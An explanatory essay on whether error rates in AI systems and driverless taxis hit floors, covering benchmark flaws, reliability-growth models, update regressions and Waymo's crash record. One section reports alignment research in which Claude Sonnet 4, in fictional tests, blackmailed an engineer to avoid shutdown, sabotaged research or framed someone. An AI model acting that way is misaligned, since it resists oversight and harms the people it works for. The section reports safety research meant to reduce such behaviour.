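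Since then, developers have put far more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a pretrained model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Pretraining loss doesn't register this stage. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. The figures for four OpenAI models, as 机器之心 gives them, are:

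| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 nats in loss and by 22 points in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's capability gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scores below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's three Sonnet models all have a loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. In Kaplan's view, loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

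Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show the same pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight models that reason before answering, capability at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as it does at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result is similar for loss measured on code, web text or mixed data. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to closed models such as OpenAI's.

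Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability at about the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index built on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on working under such restrictions. A plateau on one kind of task may therefore persist only because nobody has trained models for it.

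A high loss can also be a poor measure of ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a highly capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter, because it gives the letter a probability of zero. More realistic changes have smaller effects of the same kind. Kaplan mentions that the way developers lower the learning rate (the size of each training step) near the end of pretraining, or test data in a slightly unfamiliar format, can make the loss look worse without making the finished model worse.

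### Floors in the test

On benchmarks with an answer key, some of the remaining error may come from faulty questions or answers. GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, has 1,319 test questions. *GSM8K-Platinum* (2025) re-checked the 219 that at least one of several leading models had answered incorrectly. It removed 110 questions, mostly because their wording was ambiguous, and corrected the answers to another 10. Together, these made up about 9% of the test.

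Faulty questions had hidden a large difference between models. On the original test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B each made 45 errors, which looks like a shared floor of 3.4%. On the cleaned version, Claude made 2 errors and Llama made 17. Almost all of Claude's apparent errors came from bad questions, while Llama still had considerable room to improve at school mathematics.

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, has similar problems. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) checked 5,700 questions by hand and estimated that 6.49% of all its questions contain an error, such as a wrong key or more than one correct option. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. A model can still match a wrong key by luck, or because it saw the key in training, so these shares don't set an exact ceiling on the score.

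Automatic tests can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems and counts a solution as correct if it passes a set of such tests. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the official solution can pass even a faulty test, so scores could rise above what models could achieve without memorization.

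In all three cases, people could lower the measured error without improving any model, much as relabelling the test photographs would remove the clerk's mistakes in the earlier example.

ARC-AGI-2 is a different case because people had already shown that the test was solvable before models overcame a very high error rate on it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. The error rate fell from 97% to about 4% in 18 months.

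The 97% error was clearly reducible, since at least two people had solved each puzzle from the same grids. It reflected the limits of the models and training methods of the time. If people can do a task from the same inputs, the error they avoid is reducible, whatever the learning curves look like. But people's failures don't show that a task is impossible. On the small CIFAR-10 images, for example, a modern model has a lower error rate than the minimum estimated from human disagreement.

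### The reply from the data side

Defenders of a floor in the data can accept all of this, because falling estimates show that the earlier ones were too high, and a floor could still lie below all of them. At METR's recent rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI's loss would go from 0.732 to zero in under five years. To reach zero, a model would have to predict every token of the company's code with certainty, including variable names that a programmer chose arbitrarily. The fall has to slow before then, because the entropy of this code sets a lower limit on the loss, as it does for any other text.

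The examples are also a biased sample, because researchers write about plateaus that broke and seldom about those that held. For the emotion labels in GoEmotions, at least 33% of the error is estimated to be irreducible, and disagreement among the people who wrote the labels explains this. OpenAI's record gives no reason to expect that a better-trained model would remove that error.

In some of the examples, the floor held for the problem as first stated. When the GSM8K key had a wrong answer, Claude could not have earned the points through better arithmetic. People removed that error by changing the target. Longer context and better-matched training data also lower the loss, but longer context changes the input and therefore the irreducible error, while better data only brings a model closer to an existing limit.

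The two views therefore disagree less about whether a floor exists than about how much a plateau reveals about it. On that point, the evidence favours those who expect floors to move. A flat curve alone is weak evidence of irreducible error, and it becomes stronger only if the error does not change when developers try a larger model, other training data and a re-checked answer key. Pachocki's proposal depends on knowing what a given loss means, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among its difficulties. Nobody can yet say how much of the 0.732 nats that remained in November 2026 a better model could remove.

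## The view that correction never runs out of rare failures

A failure rate can fall forever and still stay too high for practical use. People who expect a long tail of rare failures expect this kind of slow decline rather than a strict floor. They expect developers to repair the common failure types first, after which each further improvement takes longer because the remaining types seldom appear. Engineers used reliability growth models to study this process in ordinary software long before driverless taxis existed. These models estimate or predict how a system's reliability improves with the amount of testing (National Research Council, *Reliability Growth*, 2015).

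### A fixed number of failure types

Suppose a driverless car starts with N failure types. Type i occurs at random, r_i times per mile on average, and developers repair it for good the first time it appears. The probability that it has still not appeared after t miles is exp(−r_i·t). Until it appears, it adds r_i to the car's failure rate, and afterwards it adds nothing. The expected failure rate is therefore

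failure rate after t miles = sum over all types of r_i·exp(−r_i·t)

After 10 million miles, types of different frequencies contribute very different amounts to this sum:

| How often the type occurs | Chance that it has not yet appeared | Expected failures per billion miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once per million miles | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| Once per 10 million miles | 37% | 37 |
| Once per 100 million miles | 90% | 9 |
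| Once per billion miles | 99% | 1 |

The type that occurs once per 10 million miles does the most damage. Developers have almost certainly repaired the more common type, and the rarer ones hardly ever occur. In general, r·exp(−r·t) is largest when r = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e·t), with e about 2.718. No single type can contribute more than this, so for N types

failure rate after t miles ≤ N/(e·t)

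Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) derived this bound in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* and found that it appeared to agree with a wide range of industrial and experimental data. To use it, a developer needs to estimate how many types of failure there were at the start, but not how often each one occurs.

With 1,000 types of failure, the bound after 10 million miles is one failure per 27,000 miles. The car would fail this often only if every type occurred once per 10 million miles, in which case about 368 of the 1,000 would still be undiscovered. After 100 million miles, the bound is one failure per 270,000 miles. Driving ten times as many miles always lowers the bound tenfold, so it never levels off.

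*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) lists several assumptions behind the result: each failure has one cause, repairing one type of failure leaves the others unchanged, the frequencies stay constant, and developers notice and repair every type at its first failure. If developers need d failures to find the cause, the bound becomes N·d/(e·t), so with three failures per repair the car in the example could fail as often as once per 9,000 miles. Repairs that add new faults would violate the assumptions more seriously.

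A system will have an error floor if new types of failure keep appearing, even when developers can repair each one. For example, if new road layouts, vehicles and street furniture add 50 types a year, and each type causes one failure before developers repair it, a self-driving fleet that covers 10 million miles a year will average at least one failure per 200,000 miles, however long correction continues.

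Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, independently found that the failure rate of a large program falls as 1/t over a wide range, where t is testing time. This matches a rule of thumb among software engineers that a program needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures. They argue that this is the best one can expect and that the result is usually worse. Tests also reveal little about conditions they don't cover. When a team hands over a program it has tested thoroughly, the next tester often finds important bugs quite quickly. By the same reasoning, 10 million miles driven in a dry city would be poor evidence about driving in snow.

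### An unlimited supply of types

There may be no useful limit on the number of types of rare failure. A mattress on the road, a mattress on the roof of a car and a mattress on a bicycle could each cause a different error in a driving system.

Suppose the types never run out and their frequencies fall as i^(−2). The second type is then a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, and the hundredth a ten-thousandth. If the commonest type occurs c times per mile, type i occurs c/i² times per mile. After t miles, developers will have seen most of the types that one would expect to occur at least once in that distance, which are those up to about number √(c·t). The frequencies of all the types after number m add up to about c/m. Putting √(c·t) in place of m gives the failure rate that remains:

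failure rate after t miles ≈ √(c/t)

(The exact calculation multiplies this by 0.89.) The rate still falls towards zero, but only in proportion to one over the square root of the exposure, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many miles. If the most common type of failure occurs once per 1,000 miles, the average distance between failures compares with the earlier bound as follows.

| Miles driven | Bound for 1,000 types | Unlimited types, i^(−2) |
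| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 27,000 miles | 113,000 miles |
| 100 million | 272,000 miles | 357,000 miles |
| 1 billion | 2.7 million miles | 1.1 million miles |
| 10 billion | 27 million miles | 3.6 million miles |

The car with unlimited types does better at first, because the bound describes the worst case for 1,000 types. By a billion miles it does worse, and the difference keeps growing.

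A tenfold improvement takes about 32 times the miles if the frequencies of failure types fall as i^(−3), and 1,000 times if they fall as i^(−1.5). A developer with a short record may be unable to tell which case it faces, since the two differ mainly in failure types that nobody has seen.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A log of failures contains some information about types of failure that have not yet been seen. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next failure will be of a new type. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of failures logged.

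Suppose a test fleet drives a million miles without any repairs and logs 200 failures. Twelve recurring types account for 170 of them, and each of the other 30 is the only one of its type. The share of failures that come from types not in the log is then estimated at 30/200, or about 15%. If the developers now repair all 42 known types perfectly, the failure rate should fall from one per 5,000 miles to about one per 33,000.

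The number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the miles driven, estimates the failure rate that remains after repairing every type seen. If type i occurs at random, on average r_i times per mile, the probability of seeing it exactly once in t miles is r_i·t·exp(−r_i·t). Summing over all types gives the expected number of types seen once, and dividing by t gives the sum of r_i·exp(−r_i·t), which is the remaining failure rate.

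A team that repairs each failure immediately will never see it a second time, so it has to collect the log before making repairs or replay new situations on the old version. The estimate of what is missing also depends on how finely the team sorts its failures. A collision with a parked fire truck and one with a parked school bus can count as two types seen once each, or as one type seen twice if the team groups them as collisions with stopped service vehicles. Counting them as two types raises the estimate. With either count, the estimate does not measure how dangerous the missing failures are.

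### Rare faults in IBM's software

The best-known measurements of such a tail come from Ed Adams, who published a study of faults in IBM's software in 1984. Adams examined the failure reports for nine widely used products over several years and estimated how often a user would encounter each fault. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, summarise the results, averaged over the nine products:

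| Average time between failures for one user | Share of faults | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults would each have affected a single user about once in 5,000 years. IBM could find them only because it had so many users. Across 5,000 installations, such a fault appears about once a year. Hatton (2001) concludes in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* that these faults practically never caused failures, while about 2% of the faults caused most of them.

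Repairing the most common 1.4% of faults would remove 53.7% of the failures, whereas repairing the rarest 61.6% would remove 2.9%, so early correction looks very effective and late correction nearly useless. Cobb and Mills therefore recommend testing software on a random sample of realistic uses, which tends to reveal common faults first. They calculate that each repair found this way lengthens the average time between failures 21 times as much as a repair found by testing every path through the program.

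The distribution was similar for all nine products, although they ranged from an operating system to a database. But the table can include only faults that somebody found, so it does not show how far the tail continues beyond 5,000 years. The products were also conventional, hand-written programs, and learned systems may fail in a different pattern.

Brady and colleagues point out that the equations for the failure rate also apply to any consistently defined class of faults, such as those that could cause loss of life, provided there are enough of them. The developer would then have to count only those faults and wait for each one to cause a failure.

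### Rare cases in training

Learned systems encounter rare cases during training as well as after release. A training set may contain thousands of pictures of ordinary cars and one of a car carrying a canoe. Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that when many kinds of example are this rare, a learner may have to memorise lone examples to get close to the lowest possible error. The learner can't distinguish a mistaken example from the only sample of a real group. If it ignores all lone examples, it will fail on similar cases that appear later, which together can make up a substantial share of new data. If it memorises them, it will also memorise some wrong labels. Memorising doesn't help with cases that never appeared in training, and a language model may make up an answer when the fact it needs was missing from its training data.

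The long tail could also explain the shape of learning curves. Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network learns many separate skills, starting with the ones that are most often useful. If the usefulness of the i-th skill is proportional to i^(−2), a network that has learned the first m skills has a remaining error roughly proportional to 1/m, a power law like those in the scaling studies. The smooth curve would then be the sum of many small, abrupt improvements.

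Cagnetta and colleagues list several simplified settings in which researchers have proved this explanation correct. They also cite work that found power laws in artificial data, such as random walks on networks, without this distribution of frequencies. A power-law learning curve is therefore consistent with a long tail of skills but doesn't establish that one exists.

Waymo has tested whether driving follows the same kind of curve. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 models on about 447,000 hours of human driving. Given five seconds of a scene, each model had to predict how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The loss fell roughly as a power law of the computation used in training. For the same amount of computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and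 used correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models may need the extra data to learn less common ways of driving.

They then gave the models control of a simulated car. A 30-second run counted as a failure if the car collided, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver made in the same scene. Failures fell as training budgets grew, again roughly as a power law. This matters because earlier studies had often found that better predictions on recorded drives did not lead to better driving.

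The results don't show whether the failures would eventually disappear. A power law with an added constant fitted the loss significantly better than one without, which is consistent with the loss approaching a floor. Baniodeh and colleagues could not tell whether the constant was the entropy of traffic or came from limits of their study, such as the amount of data or the simplified scene descriptions given to the models. The computing budgets spanned only a little more than a factor of 100. The simulated scenes were chosen to be interesting and varied, so the number of failures can't be converted into a rate per mile.

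### The march of nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines, where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, used this scale on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 to explain why driverless cars were taking so long. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and in Karpathy's experience every further nine takes the same amount of work. He had a perfect Waymo ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 and thought then that the technology was nearly ready. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, with more still to come.

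Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, makes the same claim about AI systems that write software. Gorman argues that it is a mistake to assume the last 10% of reliability will take about a tenth as long to reach as the first 90%. Going from 90% to 99% means removing nine out of every ten remaining failures, even though it is a gain of only nine points.

Karpathy and Gorman both argue for patience on the grounds that each nine takes the same amount of work, but this claim is optimistic compared with the earlier models of exposure. If it is true, the failure rate falls exponentially as work accumulates. Two or three nines in five years would mean halving the failure rate every six to nine months. In the exposure models, each nine takes ten or even 100 times as many total miles as the one before. Karpathy and Gorman are generalising from experience, and neither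 gives measurements to show whether the work per nine stays constant.

### What would make progress exponential

A simple model shows how each release could halve a system's failure rate with the same number of repairs each time. Suppose each failure type is 5% rarer than the one before, and developers repair the 14 most common remaining types in each release. The first release then cuts the failure rate by about half, because 0.95 to the power 14 is about 0.49. The next 14 types make up the same share of the remaining failures, so the second release halves the rate again. Ten releases reduce it to less than a thousandth of its original level. Developers could therefore make steady exponential progress without speeding up their research, by always repairing the most common failures first.

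This model also has a long tail, but unlike the models of exposure, it assumes that removing a given share of the remaining failures takes the same effort however rare those failures become. In the models of exposure, developers can't repair a type of failure until it has appeared, and a type ten times rarer takes ten times as long to appear.

The IBM data show that the difference matters even when the tail has a convenient shape. According to Brady and colleagues, the number of Adams's rarer faults at each failure rate was roughly inversely proportional to that rate, as happens when each type is rarer than the last by a constant factor, as in the model of releases. The more common faults followed a pattern equivalent to the i^(−2) tail. The failure rate of the whole system still fell only as 1/t, because somebody had to run into each rare fault before IBM could repair it. Each halving of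 the system's failure rate therefore took twice as much use as the one before, though it might have taken the same number of repairs.

With an i^(−2) tail, halving the remaining failure rate requires repairing as many new failure types as all earlier releases combined. Progress could stay exponential only if each repair covered more types than the last, for instance because a better model could handle every stopped service vehicle after learning about one.

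Developers can find rare failures faster. Simulation lets them find a failure without waiting for it to happen in use, but only if the simulator can produce it and somebody recognises it as a failure. A growing fleet also speeds up discovery. If a company's total mileage, t, doubles every year, a failure rate that falls as 1/t halves every year, and one that falls as 1/√t drops by 29% a year. Both rates fall exponentially over calendar time for as long as mileage keeps doubling every year.

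A steady trend over time therefore can't show which model is right. To find out, a developer would have to record how many miles and how many repairs each tenfold improvement took. If both numbers stay roughly constant, the optimistic model holds. If the repairs stay constant but the miles grow tenfold each time, progress depends on finding rare failures faster, and it will slow when the fleet stops growing unless simulation can find them instead.

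## The view that correction creates new errors

The long-tail estimates assumed that developers repair each type of failure permanently and break nothing else. But a repair can fail, or fix one behaviour and damage another. New users and places also lead to failures that developers have had no chance to repair. On this view, error stops falling once new faults appear as fast as developers remove old ones, even if each fault is easy to repair.

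### A balance between repairs and new faults

Suppose new faults, each the cause of one failure type, enter a system at a rate of v per year, and every failure prompts one attempt at repair. The attempt removes the fault with probability q. It also adds r new faults on average. If the system fails λ times a year, developers make λ attempts a year, so

yearly change in the number of faults = v + r·λ − q·λ

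The number of faults stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

steady failure rate = v/(q − r)

The earlier example of a fleet that meets 50 new failure types a year and drives 10 million miles is the case where q is 1 and r is 0. Two less perfect teams with the same fleet would do worse:

| Team | q | r | Failures per year | Miles between failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
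| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 50 | 200,000 |
| Careful | 0.8 | 0.1 | 71 | 140,000 |
| Careless | 0.5 | 0.4 | 500 | 20,000 |

The careless team's repairs work more than half as often as the careful team's, but its cars fail seven times as often because each of its repair attempts removes a net 0.1 faults, compared with 0.7 for the careful team. Because that net figure is so small, raising q by 0.1 would halve the careless team's failures to 250 a year, while the careful team's would fall only from 71 to 63.

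When r is at least q, repairs add at least as many faults as they remove, so faults from other sources accumulate and the total never reaches a steady state. If r is greater than q, the team would do better to stop repairing.

The steady rate does not depend on how often each fault causes a failure, but the time the system takes to reach it does. If each fault causes one failure a year, the gap between the current rate and the steady rate halves about once a year for the careful team and once every seven years for the careless one. The careless team could see its failure rate fall for a decade without realising that it would level off.

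Similar terms appear in models of ordinary software. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) explains that the early Jelinski–Moranda model assumes engineers correct every fault instantly and introduce no new ones. Sangeeta, Sharma and Bala (2019), in *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process*, include both a probability of removing a fault and a probability of introducing one, and their failure rate depends on the difference between the two. They assume that removal is more likely, which rules out the runaway case in which repairs add more faults than they remove. Their model fitted the bug reports better than five older models in 10 of 12 iterations of Eclipse, a programming tool. But one of the older models already allowed for new faults, so the better fit doesn't show how often repairs create them.

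### What an update breaks

Even retraining a model on the same data changes which cases it gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, but on 10.4% of the images only one of them was right. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and correct errors on as many. When the team replaced AlexNet, an early network, with a far more accurate one, the new network still got 3% of the images wrong that AlexNet had got right.

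Language models show larger losses. Sheng and Lu (2026) tested successive versions of small open-weight models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. On 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5. But it missed 365 (29%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Those 365 are 12% of all the questions, which is the measure Yan and colleagues use. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3 missed only 2.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly.

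Asking each question only once is an unreliable way to measure such changes, because a model that is unsure may answer differently the next time. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each, and counted only changes too large to be sampling noise. Llama 3.1 did reliably better than Llama 3 on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, and its overall accuracy was 1.6 points higher. About a quarter of the changes seen in single answers were not reliable, and 42% of the reliable changes did not show up in single answers.

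If an update consists of many repair attempts, the number of questions it fixes is proportional to q and the number it breaks is proportional to r, so the ratio of broken to fixed questions in these counts roughly estimates r/q. By Cacioli's figures, the Llama update broke 84 or 94 questions for every 100 it fixed, depending on which of two counts one uses, and the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 broke 83. At these ratios, the steady failure rate would be roughly 6 to 16 times what it would be if repairs broke nothing.

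That probably overstates r for a targeted repair. A new version of a model comes from a new round of training, and its developers were not trying to fix those particular questions. Some of the movement would also be expected by chance. A model can hardly improve on questions it nearly always answers correctly, and Qwen's losses were within the range that Cacioli obtained by randomly swapping the version labels. All these language models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the ratios may not hold for the largest ones.

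Training an existing model further can also make it lose abilities, which researchers call forgetting. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that training Qwen-2-7B on a synthetic dataset changed its answers from right to wrong on 9.1% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. Overall accuracy fell by 6.5 points, so only about 2.6% of answers can have gone from wrong to right, which means r was greater than q, at least on this test.

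*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey, found mostly low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier studies had reported. It compared almost 30 models before and after further training, question by question, on 12 benchmarks, and subtracted the changes that guessing would produce. Those changes can be large. If two models guess at random on questions with two options, the first will be right and the second wrong 25% of the time, which looks like forgetting. Larger models tended to forget less.

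The losses were uneven, however. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge and brought gains mainly in mathematics. Averaging these results would hide the losses from anyone who needs answers about culture or general knowledge. Some apparent forgetting also reflects a change in how a model responds. For example, a model given extra training on code might answer a question about the US president and then continue with lines of code, which made the answer hard to extract.

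### Repairs that cover only the tested cases

A repair can remove the failures that developers test for but leave the underlying fault in place. This apparently happened when a fix for errors involving parked fire trucks did not cover school buses. The most detailed measurements of this problem come from alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a fault in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4. Their tests put the model in fictional situations where it worked on its own towards a strong goal and could reach it by unethical means. It might blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. The team then trained copies of it on different data:

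| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, model also explains its ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

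Thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situations removed only a third of the misbehaviour. Examples that included reasons removed almost all of it on the tests. But training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. So q looks close to 1 on the tests, but the audits suggest that the broader fault remained. Such training also makes the tests less useful for detecting the fault.

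The advice data generalised better. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model explains what to do and why, so they look little like the tests. Training on them gave the same test result with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did best on an overall measure of misbehaviour in the audits. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour on the tests was 19% without the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

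Anthropic's released models fit this pattern, although they differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had none of that training.

Teaching principles does not always work either. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less successful attempt with a similar method, in which models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same on realistic tests as models trained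 on documents about misaligned AI. The experiments used different models and documents, and either could explain the different results.

Anthropic's own researchers still consider the problem unsolved. About seven months after the paper on teaching reasons, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an overall judgement rather than a measurement, but it comes from a team that investigates such failures. It suggests that the advice data are an unusually good repair and that q is typically lower.

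### New uses and new places

New faults can appear even when nobody changes the model. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. Kutasov and colleagues explain that this had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but was not enough once models began to act on their own with tools. They conclude that this gap was largely responsible for the blackmail. Moving a driverless fleet to a city with different roads can also produce new faults. Attackers also keep v above zero, because they look for new weaknesses after each repair.

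There is less evidence about the size of v than about the other two terms, partly because developers influence v when they decide when to enter another city or give a model another tool. After a single expansion, the failure rate rises, then falls as the developers correct the new faults. A lasting floor requires a continuing supply of new faults. If a company expands whenever its failure rate becomes tolerable, the rate may stay near that level for years, even if the company's repairs are excellent. The plateau would then reflect the company's decisions about growth and would be weak evidence of how reliable the system could become.

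### Whether better engineering removes the floor

Critics reply that q and r depend on how developers work, and that regression tests, staged releases and broader training can improve both. The evidence on r supports the critics. Yan and colleagues trained new models with a penalty that grows as their outputs move away from the old model's, and gave it extra weight on images the old model had classified correctly. In one comparison, this cut the share of images that only the new model misclassified from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's overall error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%.

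Cacioli cites an adapter between language model versions that reduced such losses by up to 40%. If the careless team could cut r by 40%, from 0.4 to 0.24, its failures would fall from 500 to 192 a year. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that mixing pretraining data back into later training greatly reduces forgetting. A developer who no longer has that data can have the model generate similar text. Even when a model has enough capacity and the right data, how much it forgets still depends on how developers train it.

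Regression tests lower r, but they also lower q, because rejecting an update discards any working repair in it. Suppose 40% of the careless team's updates add one new fault each, whether or not the repair works, and tests catch three quarters of them. The team then rejects 30% of its updates. Its q falls from 0.5 to 0.35, but r falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and failures drop from 500 to 200 a year. A staged release can reveal some of the faults the tests miss before they reach most users.

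Keeping the old model available is another safeguard, with mixed results so far. Sheng and Lu used the old model for the 10% of requests on which the new version seemed most likely to have regressed. In three trials that chose these requests by comparing the two versions' outputs, this recovered 27% to 31% of the answers the new version had broken. Accuracy clearly improved in only one trial, by 1.8 points. In the other two, the old model's own mistakes cancelled the benefit.

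Improving q and r has a limited effect if developers can repair only one fault at a time, after it has caused a failure. Even the perfect team has 50 failures a year, one for each new fault. To have fewer, developers must slow the arrival of faults, find them before they cause failures, or make repairs that remove several at once. In the last case, q becomes the average number of faults removed per attempt, which can exceed 1. With q at 3 and r at 0.1, the fleet would have 17 failures a year.

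There is some evidence that repairs can work beyond the tests used to develop them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large, while largely preserving general ability. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten failures were already well understood and had public benchmarks, which makes them easier to address than faults first discovered in use.

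## What driverless taxis show

Driverless taxis test the four views in a case where errors can injure people. Waymo keeps correcting its taxis' software. It must report their crashes to the US government and file a public notice when it finds a safety defect. These documents show that the taxis crash at a far lower rate than human drivers, but that a few kinds of mistake recurred after Waymo deployed a fix.

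### The crash record

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers 220 million miles to the end of March 2026, all without a human driver in the car. Compared with people driving in the same areas, the taxis had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 82% fewer that caused any reported injury. In September 2026 Waymo extended the comparison to the end of June and 271.3 million miles:

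| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | 95% interval | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.032 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 | −82% |

The intervals come from applying Waymo's method, an exact Poisson calculation, to the crash counts that its figures imply. They account for random variation in the number of taxi crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark.

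The 95% reduction comes from comparing the taxis' three crashes involving a serious injury or death with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count was already three in March, when the expected human figure was 50, and the reduction rose to 95% because the taxis drove another 50 million miles without another such crash. The count could still rise, because Waymo lists a crash's status as unknown if it can't get the police report in time. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately because the fleet has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

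The taxis' injury-crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark. It ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The taxis' rate is 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco but only 65% below it in Los Angeles, mostly because the benchmark differs between the two cities.

These totals don't show whether the crash rate is still falling. Waymo pools all its miles since the service began, across many software versions, because smaller groups would contain too few crashes. Subtracting the March figures from the June ones gives roughly 28 injury crashes in the added miles, or about 0.55 per million, compared with about 0.70 before. That may be an improvement, but chance could also produce a difference this size.

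### How fair the comparison is

Waymo builds the benchmark from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven, limited to passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. Crashes are more frequent in dense districts, so Waymo weights each district by how much its taxis drive there. It counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

Both sides of the comparison count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human-driven cars collide, both belong in the count because the total of human-driven miles includes the miles of both. Nationally there are 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a taxi fleet with the lower number would make the taxis look much worse than they are.

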